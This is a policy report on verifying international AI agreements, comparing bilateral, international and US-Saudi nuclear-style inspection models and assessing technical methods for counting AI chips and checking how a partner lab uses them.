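
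President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

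None of these announced terms lets either country enter the other's data centres or demand its records. The promise about military decisions is an assurance, and one of the hardest kinds to check. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and say it would still be "limited" after five years of serious effort.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that even the incident channel would first require both governments to make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then to agree on when to notify each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. If he is right, an inspectorate covering both countries is a long way off, though a smaller group of states could still create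 its own.

The UN has no AI inspectors. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess existing research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet to discuss policy. Both deal only with non-military AI, and the resolution that created them gives neither the power to demand declarations from a lab or send inspectors to a data centre.

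### Secrets

A company or an army might refuse inspection because the inspectors could leak what they learn. This fear has damaged verification before. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Negotiations collapsed in 2001. The Board warns that even the location or capacity of a state's AI compute could reveal other strategic information.

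Harack and colleagues take the danger seriously, noting that an inspector's memory, unlike a computer's, cannot be wiped. They would therefore let human assessors see only material the lab had agreed to show them inside the neutral data centre. For each question, the assessor would send out one bit of information, in effect "compliant" or "not compliant". Afterwards, the assessor might have to stay out of government and the main AI companies for some years. In the most extreme version, assessors would live in isolation for years, which the authors consider unworkable in most situations.

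Assessors have worked under milder versions of such controls. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in closely guarded rooms. The neutral data centre is less certain, because Harack and colleagues say its main security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The Board also doubts that the privacy features of current chips would withstand every state's attacks. The reply is therefore fairly good for a commercial lab mainly worried about competitors, but much weaker for a military lab.

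Bilateral inspection could also expose secrets. At the hypothetical lab, the supplier already knows its original model, but its inspectors might see the partner's private data or new training methods, which the supplier could use in its own products. An international agency would have no products to improve, but it would have to hire inspectors from many countries, some of which might be the partner's rivals.

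### Delay

An inspectorate might also arrive too late. The IAEA began in 1957, but its model agreement for inspecting all of a state's nuclear material came only in the early 1970s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts the gap at 13 years. An AI chip would be long obsolete after such a delay. The Board reports that the most optimistic experts think verification built into chips would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach production at scale, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

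Unpredictable progress makes it difficult even to decide how often inspectors should visit. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how long a state would need to make enough uranium for a bomb and schedule visits at shorter intervals. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly and the link between training compute and performance is poorly understood. A yearly inspection might miss the whole period in which a lab trained and used a forbidden model.

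The best answer to the delay objection is to start with simple checks. MIRI says states could begin in-person chip counts "almost immediately" with current technology, though admitting inspectors would require a tighter and more detailed agreement. The IAEA also started small, inspecting particular plants and materials for years before it had its model agreement. Harack and colleagues think monitoring equipment that sits outside the chips might take as little as several months of focused work to develop, whereas new functions inside chips would take years.

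This answer solves part of the problem. A small group of states could send people to count the hypothetical lab's racks long before the group had a neutral data centre. But the count would reveal little about how the lab used them, because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse observe, computations leave no physical traces. A supplier can already carry out the simple checks that states could start soon, so in its first years an international inspectorate would improve the credibility of the findings more than their depth.

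### Sovereignty

Partner governments have their own reasons to resist inspection. Leicht, who writes about AI exports rather than verification, observes that many countries want a reliable supply of AI without exposing themselves to foreign pressure. Suppliers market some AI deals as "sovereign" compute, but the buyer still depends on them for maintenance and new models. Leicht adds that some countries, wary of American leverage, have adopted policies to rely less on the United States.

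Inspection by the supplier deepens this dependence, because the government that controls the next delivery can also see inside the partner's data centres. International inspection has difficulties too. The Board expects some states to see verification as "overly intrusive" interference in their domestic affairs, and a board of many members might include the partner's regional rivals. A country that bought chips to have them on its own soil would find a neutral data centre especially hard to accept.

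Still, an international body can offer a partner what a supplier can't: a vote on the rules, inspections of the supplier too, and a clean report that the partner could use to answer false accusations. That might persuade a government that objects mainly to American control. A government that objects to any foreigner in its data centres would prefer indirect verification, in which its own regulator inspects the lab and outsiders check the regulator. The supplier and the neighbour would then again be relying partly on the partner's word, this time from its regulator.

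## The case for bilateral rules applied by outside inspectors

A partner government that objects both to inspection by its supplier and to rules from an international board might still accept a compromise in which it negotiates the terms with the supplier and an outside body checks whether it keeps them. Two governments can usually agree on terms faster than twenty, and the outside inspectors have no sales to protect. However, they can inspect only what the two governments have agreed to let them see.

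No AI agreement works this way yet. The closest example is a nuclear deal that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026. The two governments wrote the inspection rules themselves, and the IAEA would apply them.

### The US-Saudi nuclear agreement

Before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to a country, US law requires a cooperation agreement with its government. Officials call this a 123 agreement, after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that there are 26 such agreements and that the Saudi one has a 30-year term. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the Saudi agreement on July 20 and his Saudi counterpart, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed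 it on July 22. A bilateral safeguards agreement accompanies the Saudi agreement and sets out the inspections.

The talks took more than ten years. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, says they stalled because Saudi Arabia would not adopt the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce both reactor fuel and material for a bomb. The Trump administration dropped both demands. The agreement instead provides for a two-year joint study of uranium enrichment. If both governments then agree in writing, enrichment in the kingdom could go up to 5% uranium-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, and after a further study up to 20%. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%, but most of the enrichment work needed to produce it is done by the time uranium reaches 20%. President Trump has said there will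 be no enrichment.

The agreement had not entered into force by early December 2026. Congress has 90 days to block it, a period that ends on December 13 according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency. *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, announced a resolution to do so in October. On December 4, ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported that a Senate vote on the resolution was still expected. The sponsors will probably fail, because they need majorities in both chambers, and two-thirds of each if Trump vetoes the resolution.

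Even then, the two governments would still have to exchange diplomatic letters. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, though the text of the agreement contains no such condition. The IAEA's board would also have to approve the safeguards agreement before any joint nuclear work starts. Nobody has therefore tested the inspection terms in practice.

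The deal went to Congress on August 24. The Arms Control Association, which reviewed the papers submitted with the agreement (published as House Document 119-191), gives that date for the letter to the Speaker of the House. Reuters' *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) also reported at the time that the agreement had gone to Congress on Monday, August 24. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) gives July 24, which is a month too early. The 90-day count began only on September 14.

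### What the IAEA could inspect

The safeguards agreement requires any enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication or related research that the two countries undertake together to take place on a list of covered sites. Saudi Arabia must give the IAEA the list and describe the use and contents of each building where joint work happens. It must also report related manufacturing, nuclear imports from the United States and exports of covered material, and submit a ten-year plan for its nuclear fuel activities. The first declaration is due within 180 days, and Saudi Arabia must update it every year.

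The IAEA decides how often to visit, but must keep visits to the minimum the agreement's purpose requires. It gives 24 hours' notice, or two hours if its inspectors are already on the site. The inspectors can take environmental samples, usually by wiping surfaces to pick up particles that nuclear work leaves behind. If a visit leaves a question open, the United States and Saudi Arabia must consult the IAEA immediately about how to resolve it.

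Much of this comes from the Additional Protocol, whose model text has the same 180-day period, yearly updates and two notice periods. The main differences are where the rules apply and what happens when inspectors suspect something elsewhere. The table follows the Arms Control Association's reading of the Saudi text.

| | US-Saudi bilateral safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
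| Who inspects | IAEA | IAEA |
| Places | Covered sites, where the two countries work together | The whole nuclear programme, including places without nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops |
| Declarations | Joint activities, covered sites, imports from the United States | Nuclear research, manufacturing and relevant imports across the country |
| Uranium mines and mills | Apparently outside, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone | Inside |
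| Notice | 24 hours, or two hours if inspectors are on the site | The same |
| Environmental samples | At covered sites | At particular places, and over wide areas if the IAEA's board approves the method |
| Suspicion about an undeclared place | The United States and Saudi Arabia consult the IAEA | The IAEA can request access to the place |

Even the Additional Protocol doesn't give inspectors unrestricted access to buildings. The protocol's model text provides for environmental sampling at places the state has not declared. But the IAEA chooses the place, and a state that cannot grant access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.

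Saudi Arabia also has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers all its peaceful nuclear material and would continue to apply alongside the new agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* dates the IAEA agreement to 2009. For years Saudi Arabia combined it with a Small Quantities Protocol, which reduces safeguards requirements for states with little or no nuclear material. The Arms Control Association says the country moved to full safeguards only in 2024. The comprehensive agreement also lets the IAEA ask for a special inspection of an undeclared place, a power it has seldom used.

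### The administration's case

Saudi Arabia refused the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol for over a decade but accepted short-notice visits by the agency once a bilateral agreement set the rule. This is a good argument for the compromise, because the realistic alternative may have been no extra inspections. Secretary of State Marco Rubio made a commercial version of the argument, saying that Saudi Arabia could have turned to China or Russia and that the United States is "not the only show in town", according to KJLH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*.

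Officials also say that the terms are strong in themselves. The Star's *US nuclear power pact with Saudi Arabia lacks strict guardrails, letter says* (2026) reports the State Department's position that the draft contained everything the law requires. This is true with respect to the Additional Protocol, which the law doesn't make a condition. If a new cooperation agreement lacks the protocol, the president has to justify the omission in a report to Congress, and the administration submitted that report in November 2025. In its public assessment of the deal, the administration says that the bilateral agreement gives "added confidence" against material being diverted to a bomb.

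The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, also supports the arrangement. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, quotes him describing "added layers of very stringent verification". WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that he considers the inspection provisions satisfactory even without the Additional Protocol. His opinion matters because his inspectors would carry out the inspections, although the head of any inspectorate has reason to welcome more access.

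Supporters also point to the deal's commercial terms. Saudi Arabia agrees to work with "qualified suppliers" on reactors, fuel and the rest of the fuel cycle, and Menton says this allegedly secures the United States a privileged role in the programme. If American companies took part in every sensitive activity, the agreement would cover every sensitive site, and its narrow scope would matter much less. But the Arms Control Association points out that the two governments can agree to add any company to the list of qualified suppliers. Saudi Arabia has already sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies.

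### Places off the list

Senator John Cornyn, a Republican supporter, told reporters that the IAEA would monitor the Saudi programme closely and "we would know if there were anything different going on". The Arms Control Association's main criticism is that this may be true only of the covered sites. Mines and mills that Saudi Arabia runs alone would apparently fall outside the new rules, so the IAEA might not learn how much uranium ore the country holds. The association also infers from the consultation clause that Saudi Arabia would not have to open undeclared places to inspectors.

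This inference is probably right, though the text leaves some doubt. In its September 1 analysis, the Arms Control Association wrote that the agreement did not appear to allow such access. Two weeks later, its *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) said that it would not. Menton treats the matter as unclear and advises Congress to ask. The details the two governments have yet to write could settle it, as could two side letters the administration has classified. Merkley, who has read the letters, says there is no reason to keep them secret.

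Saudi Arabia already provides an example of this gap. The administration's own assessment notes that the kingdom declined to comment on reports of "an undeclared nuclear site" near al Uyaynah. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that Saudi Arabia has broken its treaty obligations, so the reports may be unfounded. The Additional Protocol would allow the IAEA to ask to take samples there to check, but under the bilateral agreement, a question about such a site would apparently lead to talks between the IAEA and the two governments.

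The gap could also widen. The Arms Control Association cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the joint study doesn't support an American-built enrichment plant, Saudi Arabia could enrich uranium alone or with another supplier after ten years. Such a plant would presumably be off the list too, so the comprehensive agreement would still apply to its nuclear material, but inspectors would not have the extra access that the bilateral agreement gives them.

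Another objection is that easier terms for one country can lead others to seek the same. Menton notes that the UAE's agreement, which requires the Additional Protocol and rules out enrichment, allows for revision if a neighbour gets easier terms from Washington. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis might now seek looser terms, and what the next customer will want. Bilateral rules are vulnerable to this kind of bargaining even when the same international agency applies all of them, because the agency has no say over which rules each pair of governments agrees to.

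Suppliers can limit such bargaining by agreeing on minimum terms among themselves. In 2011, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 members, adopted a guideline that makes an Additional Protocol, or an approved regional arrangement, a condition for exporting enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association cites this guideline against Rubio's argument about rivals. Russia and China are supposed to follow it too, and neither has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology so far. But the guideline isn't binding, and an American exception would give the others a reason to ignore it. The exporters of AI chips have no comparable group that includes both the United States and China.

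Congress could approve the deal while trying to fix it, as Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) advocates. The Arms Control Association explains that a resolution of approval can attach conditions to exports, and that Congress did this for nuclear trade with China. According to EFI Foundation's *Moniz in The Economist Assessing U.S-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, the former US energy secretary Ernest Moniz wants extensive verification of all possible Saudi nuclear sites. Requiring this would close the largest gap and keep the trade that supporters value, but it would also reopen the issue that had stalled the talks for years, and Saudi Arabia might refuse again. Milder conditions, such as publishing the side letters, would be easier to obtain but would not give inspectors access to unlisted buildings.

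### A covered-site agreement for the hypothetical lab

Suppose the hypothetical AI lab and its supplier copied the Saudi terms and chose an independent technical body to apply them. Only the lab's data centre would be covered. Within 180 days, the lab would declare its buildings, its 35,000 chips and the research it does there, and it would update the declaration every year. Inspectors could arrive on a day's notice.

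This timetable is slow for AI. The 2024 US programme for foreign data centres required reports every six months. For the first 180 days the inspectors would have no declaration to check, though they could use the supplier's shipping records instead. They would learn little from a ten-year plan about a lab that expects to buy a new generation of chips every year or two.

Inspectors would be good at finding missing hardware, because a lab that had shipped 500 chips (seven racks) abroad could hardly bring them back in 24 hours. The supplier's own staff could count the hardware equally well, so using outside inspectors would mainly make the result more credible to other states.

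Barred rentals of processing time are much harder to detect on these terms. A day's notice does limited harm in nuclear inspection because traces of uranium can survive a clean-up. A data centre, however, can end a barred customer's job in seconds and then edit the records, and even two hours' notice would be more than enough time to do this. Inspectors would need records of the months before the visit that the lab could not alter. The Saudi text allows for "other objective measures" besides environmental samples, and an AI agreement could use a similar phrase to require such records.

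The agreement would probably not reveal a copy of the weights running at an unlisted second site. The Saudi terms require reports only on imports from the United States, so under similar terms the lab would not have to declare chips bought elsewhere. Inspectors at the covered site might still notice a warning sign, such as a large unexplained transfer of data out of the building. The consultation clause would then have the supplier and the lab discuss what to do next. If both wanted to avoid a scandal, they could delay or narrow the inquiry, which is the conflict of interest that outside inspection should prevent.

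In the nuclear case, a comprehensive agreement also applies everywhere in Saudi Arabia. The AI version would have no equivalent, so inspectors would have no rights outside the covered data centre. The same wording would therefore give weaker protection in AI than in the nuclear case.

How much this matters depends on where the partner buys its chips. If they all come from one supplier, and the agreement covers every building that houses them, the lab will have few other places to run a frontier model at large scale. Menton similarly notes of the Saudi deal that Washington may not think such an agreement sufficient for a country that works with non-American suppliers. So a covered-site agreement would suit a partner like G42, which has given up Chinese technology, better than one that buys from both American and Chinese suppliers.

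Better drafting could close some of the gaps. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the conditions on American nuclear exports also apply to material that the partner produces with those exports. An AI agreement could likewise apply to every model that the lab fine-tunes from the supplier's weights, wherever it runs. The lab could then no longer claim that the jointly fine-tuned model was its own to use freely. But inspectors would still not know where copies were, so they would also need the right to visit any other data centre that the lab owned or rented if evidence suggested a copy was there. The lab could grant this right for its own buildings. For a data centre belonging to another company or to the armed forces, the host government would have to agree, so a contract between two companies would not be enough.

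The parties would also have to find an inspector. The United States and Saudi Arabia could turn to the IAEA, which has trained staff and its own board, but AI has no equivalent. A private auditor could do the work, but if the lab paid the fees and could change auditors, the auditor would have a reason to avoid unwelcome findings. Even in the Saudi case, Menton finds it unclear who would pay for the extra inspections, since the agreement provides only that the IAEA will get its costs back and that the two governments "may contribute". An AI agreement could reduce the auditor's conflict of interest by making both parties pay in advance and letting neither dismiss the inspector alone.

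### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Union already has an outside inspector for AI models in the European Commission, although the Commission enforces public law rather than an agreement between a supplier and its partner. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The rules apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, wherever it is based.

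The Commission can require a company to hand over its technical documentation and any other information needed to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, or if one of the most capable models may pose serious risks across the EU, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code. It can also order the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access for an evaluation.

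None of the American chip rules in force in December 2026 gives an inspector a comparable right to examine a model. The Commission's experts could learn what the model can do and how well its developer has tested it. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models don't authorise anyone to enter a data centre to count chips or find out who rents them. Checks under those provisions also test compliance with European law, so a lab could pass every one while breaking its promise to the supplier about resale or barred customers.

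The Commission would probably have no authority over the hypothetical lab. If the lab used its models only for research at home, it would not be putting anything on the European market. The Act also excludes AI made exclusively for military or national security purposes, and research on models before their release, so it would not cover forbidden weapons research either.

Selling the jointly fine-tuned model in Europe might not change this. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original did. Fine-tuning normally uses much less. The supplier would probably remain answerable for the original model, and the lab would have few duties under these rules.

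The Commission can, however, inspect the supplier if it sells its models in Europe. No bilateral arrangement between an American company and a Gulf lab provides this. A partner worried about the model it is buying might benefit if the Commission ordered the supplier to fix a fault, although the Act's confidentiality rules would keep many of the details from the partner.

A supplier and its partner could also copy the method without involving the Commission. Their contract could give named experts the same kinds of access to test any model derived from the supplier's weights. Because this clause would apply to derived models wherever they were held, it would suit fine-tuning better than a list of sites does. The experts could still test only the copies that the lab showed them.

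### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to admitting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. These outside experts work within a company, where they can follow a model's development instead of seeing only the finished product.

Stationing evaluators on site permanently would address the problem of giving notice before inspections. Evaluators who are there when a computing job starts don't have to rely on records staff show them the next day, and they can ask the engineers what the job is for. They might also notice changes that wouldn't appear in any declaration, such as a team that suddenly stops discussing its work.

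But this is still a company's promise to be checked, much like G42's plan to log the use of its chips. Its value will depend on which systems the evaluators can see, whether they can publish findings the company dislikes, and whether the company can send them away. If the company chooses its evaluators, pays them and approves their reports, there would be little independent verification even with outsiders on its premises.

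The two pledges bind American suppliers but don't oblige a foreign partner to admit anyone. They could still provide some information about a joint project if the model stays with the supplier. OpenAI itself makes the changes to the Emirati version of ChatGPT, so an evaluator with enough access at OpenAI could examine the extra training and perhaps the logs of how the partner uses the model. If the supplier has handed over the weights, as in the hypothetical case, an evaluator at its headquarters could confirm what it sent and when, but not what the receiving lab did afterwards.

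A supplier could go further and make embedded evaluators a condition of delivery. This would be easiest in a joint laboratory like the one Nvidia and the Technology Innovation Institute run in Abu Dhabi, where the partner already works alongside a foreign company's staff. The host government would have to accept foreign experts who report to someone other than the supplier, and might in return want to choose evaluators to work at the supplier's headquarters. But an evaluator at the partner lab would see only that lab's rooms and systems, and could miss a copy of the weights on someone else's machines.

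## Whether chips and their use can be checked at a partner's site

Whoever sends them, inspectors have to find out whether the declared chips are still at the partner lab, whether the lab uses them as it says, and whether it has other chips somewhere else. They can count chips with existing methods. Checking what the chips do is much harder, and a small hidden site may escape every method now available.

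Four technical reviews cover most of the options. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, grouped by whose cooperation each one needs. A state can use satellites, whistleblowers, energy data, customs data and financial intelligence without the suspect's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's permission. Location tracking and automatic reporting by chips need the manufacturers' cooperation. Avellar, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also covers ten methods, but chose those that the United States could put into practice within about a year.

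The other two reviews, which consider what would work against a determined state, are more cautious. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that the vast majority of the approaches they examined need years of research before they can be used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six "layers" of verification: security features inside chips, taps on the network between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. The paper notes that a violator will choose whichever route inspectors watch least, so even a perfect count of the chips at one site adds little if nobody can look for a second site.

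| Method | What it checks | State in late 2026 | How a lab could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting by serial number | Declared chips | Ready to use | Dummy servers with copied labels |
| Seals and cameras | Declared chips | Routine in nuclear inspection, adaptable to data centres | Faked video, repairs used as cover |
| Location by signal delay | Declared chips | Prototype on one chip type, Nvidia version in development | Stolen chip keys, fast private lines |
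| Audits of usage records | Use | Feasible within about a year | Edited logs, front companies |
| Partial re-running of training | Use | Needs research and computers that both sides trust | Faked training records |
| Power sensors and network taps | Use | Need research and new equipment | Small jobs hidden in measurement error |
| Satellite images | Other sites | Work above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
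| Supply-chain records | Other sites | In use | Intermediaries, older chips |
| Whistleblowers | All three | Could start quickly, effectiveness unclear | Small, closely watched teams |

### Counting the declared chips

In Avellar's procedure, the lab first sends the inspector its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks, its shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will be present. On site, the inspector checks a random sample of chips against the list and photographs them. The sample has to come from the list of chips shipped, because a sample taken from the racks could never include a chip that has left the building.

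The size of the sample follows from a standard formula. Suppose the list has N chips, D of them are missing, and the inspector picks n at random. The probability P of picking at least one missing chip is:

P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that every chip in the sample is still in place, so subtracting it from 1 gives the probability of finding at least one chip missing.

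The hypothetical lab has 35,000 chips. If 750 are missing, about 2.1% of the total, the inspector needs a sample of about 140 to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. If only 75 are missing, the sample must be about 1,370. The required sample size is roughly 3 × N/D, where N is the total number of chips and D is the number missing, so a diversion one-tenth the size requires a sample about ten times as large.

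An inspector could also visit repeatedly. A sample of 140 has only about a 26% chance of exposing 75 missing chips, but ten visits with a fresh sample each time would raise that chance to about 95%. A lab planning to keep the chips away for a year would have to take that risk seriously. But 75 chips are about one rack, which is probably enough to run a copy of a frontier model, and the lab might have finished with them before the tenth visit.

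These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The list is complete and correct.
- The lab cannot predict the sample or bring chips back before the inspector asks for them.
- The inspector picks individual chips from across the whole site. Two complete racks also contain about 140 chips, but if the lab had replaced ten racks with dummies, checking two at random would have only a 4% chance of finding one.
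- The inspector always recognises a missing chip. If dummies fool the inspector half the time, the sample for 750 missing chips doubles to about 280.

The last assumption is the most doubtful. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar reports that they allegedly replaced the missing servers with non-working replicas carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection. Checking a larger sample of servers doesn't help if the stickers fool inspectors every time.

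Avellar therefore suggests using serial numbers as a first screen and then cryptographically checking the identity of some chips. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with the key. A replica can't produce the right signature. The inspector would still have to check that the signature came from the machine in the rack, and not over the network from the real chip in another country.

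A gap isn't proof of diversion either, because chips break. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate the hypothetical lab would replace about 160 a year, and after one year a sample of 140 would have nearly an even chance of including a chip that had been removed for a good reason. The inspector would need repair records to distinguish these chips from diverted ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends verifying that chips are decommissioned when their owner declares them obsolete or broken, so that nobody can quietly resell them.

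### Seals, cameras and signal delay

Inspectors can use seals to keep a chip count valid between visits. The IAEA puts a seal with a unique identifier on a container, and inspectors later check whether anyone has opened it. Sealing AI racks is less convenient because technicians have to open them for repairs, so inspectors would need a record or video of each opening.

Inspectors can use cameras to check a site remotely. Avellar recommends that each camera hold a digital certificate, so that inspectors can tell which device produced the footage, and that every camera be in view of another. Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee can carry one through the building while an inspector on a video link tells them what to do, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code. Avellar rates both methods below a visit, mainly because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

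Under this proposal, the US government could also demand particular chips back. The lab would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff would check them. Avellar expects such requests to add only a small fraction to ordinary replacements. That would be true if the government requested a few chips a month, but requesting 140 from the hypothetical lab would nearly double its yearly replacements.

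Measuring signal delay takes much less labour. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply over fibre that takes 5 milliseconds can't have come from more than 500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow down the chip's possible location. This method can show whether a chip is in Abu Dhabi or Shanghai, but not whether it is in the covered data centre or a warehouse across the street.

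Engineers have made a rudimentary version of location verification work on Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation the hypothetical lab has. Avellar estimates that the software in the chips would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A pending US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification on exported chips. The method can't locate chips in transit or in storage, because they have to be running and connected to reply.

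Avellar rates the method's effectiveness as high, but Scher and Thiergart think it probably needs chips with better protection against tampering. Someone who extracts a chip's key can answer the server from anywhere. A lab with a fast private line might also make a distant chip seem closer if the server's operator assumes ordinary internet speeds. The high rating seems fair for a company acting alone, but too generous for a lab helped by a state's engineers.

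The supplier country is better placed than an international inspector to check declared chips. Its companies have the sales records, and Nvidia would run the servers that measure delay. The US government can also require a chip count as a condition of a licence. An international inspector would first have to get the sales records from the supplier country.

But this advantage depends on good records. Nvidia sells some chips through server makers, distributors and resellers. Avellar notes that export filings show what suppliers have shipped in total, not what is at a site now, and that ordinary US record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The 2024 programme for foreign data centres did require them, but the government has repealed it. BIS also has few staff for the job, so it would probably have to rely on private auditors. If a lab buys chips from several countries, an international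 inspector could count them all in one visit, provided every supplier shared its list.

### Records of what the chips did

Even if inspectors counted every chip at a site correctly, they would miss a rental to a barred firm, a month of forbidden weapons research on 5,000 of the declared chips, or a second site. To find the rental or the research, they need evidence of what the declared chips did.

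They can start with the lab's own accounts. In a 30-day month, 35,000 chips provide 25.2 million chip-hours, and the lab would have to explain how it spent them. In the audits that Avellar proposes, the operator gathers logs and bills for each customer and estimates the computing done as:

operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. The operator adds up all the jobs, checks the total against the hours it billed, and reports twice a year. When Avellar wrote, the United States didn't directly regulate access to chips over the internet. The November 2026 rule now sets a threshold for restricted customers, so such audits would have a legal limit to check against.

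The operator produces all these records, so agreement between them does not prove that they are accurate. A barred firm using a front company would appear in the accounts as an ordinary customer. Inspectors would need company registers and ownership data to identify the firm; sensors on the chips would not help.

Power meters provide an independent check on the declared total. If the declared jobs should have drawn 70 megawatts and the site drew 80, inspectors can ask what used the other 10. They can also check whether a declared job ran unusually slowly, which might mean that the lab was using some of the chips for something else. But inspectors would have to know how efficiently each job should run, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved research problem.

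Even if inspectors could account for the lab's computing to within 3%, the unexplained part would equal 1,050 chips running all month. Inspectors would miss a rental below the US threshold. They might also miss some weapons research since, as Avellar notes, some of the most dangerous uses may not need exceptionally large amounts of compute.

Power data also can't show whether research is permitted. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might learn to tell training from ordinary use of a finished model, especially if they first saw examples of the site's work. But the hypothetical lab is allowed to do both, and training a model for weapons design could look much like training one for chemistry.

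### Re-running part of the training

Inspectors can test a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the lab saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used in each interval. Inspectors choose an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its start and repeat the training. If the declaration is true, they should get approximately the next saved copy. They only have to repeat a small part of the run, because the lab doesn't know in advance which part they will choose.

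Re-running the work would catch a lab that claimed to be training an Arabic language model while doing something else, unless the lab had faked the saved copies. Researchers have found ways to fake them, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that inspectors need further tests to detect the fakes. Re-running also covers only the work the lab declared, so inspectors would have to combine it with accounts of how the chips' time was used to show that no large job was missing.

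They would also need to do it on computers that both sides trust. The lab wouldn't want its data and methods on the inspectors' computers, and the inspectors couldn't fully trust the lab's. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". Harack and colleagues propose the neutral data centre partly for this purpose, but nobody could build one in time for an agreement that starts next month.

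The jointly fine-tuned model is easier to check because the supplier has the original weights, can get the same type of chip, and had its own staff on the project. It could repeat part of the fine-tuning in its own data centre without learning much new. An international inspector would first have to persuade the supplier to share its original model.

### Monitoring equipment

Inspectors could also record the data that passes between chips and compare it with what a declared job should produce. A tap between server racks would be easier to install than one between individual chips, but would capture less. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

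*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (June 2026) instead proposes recording everything that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. It aims to do this without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to compare this raw evidence with the lab's declarations. The proposal does not cover undeclared chips.

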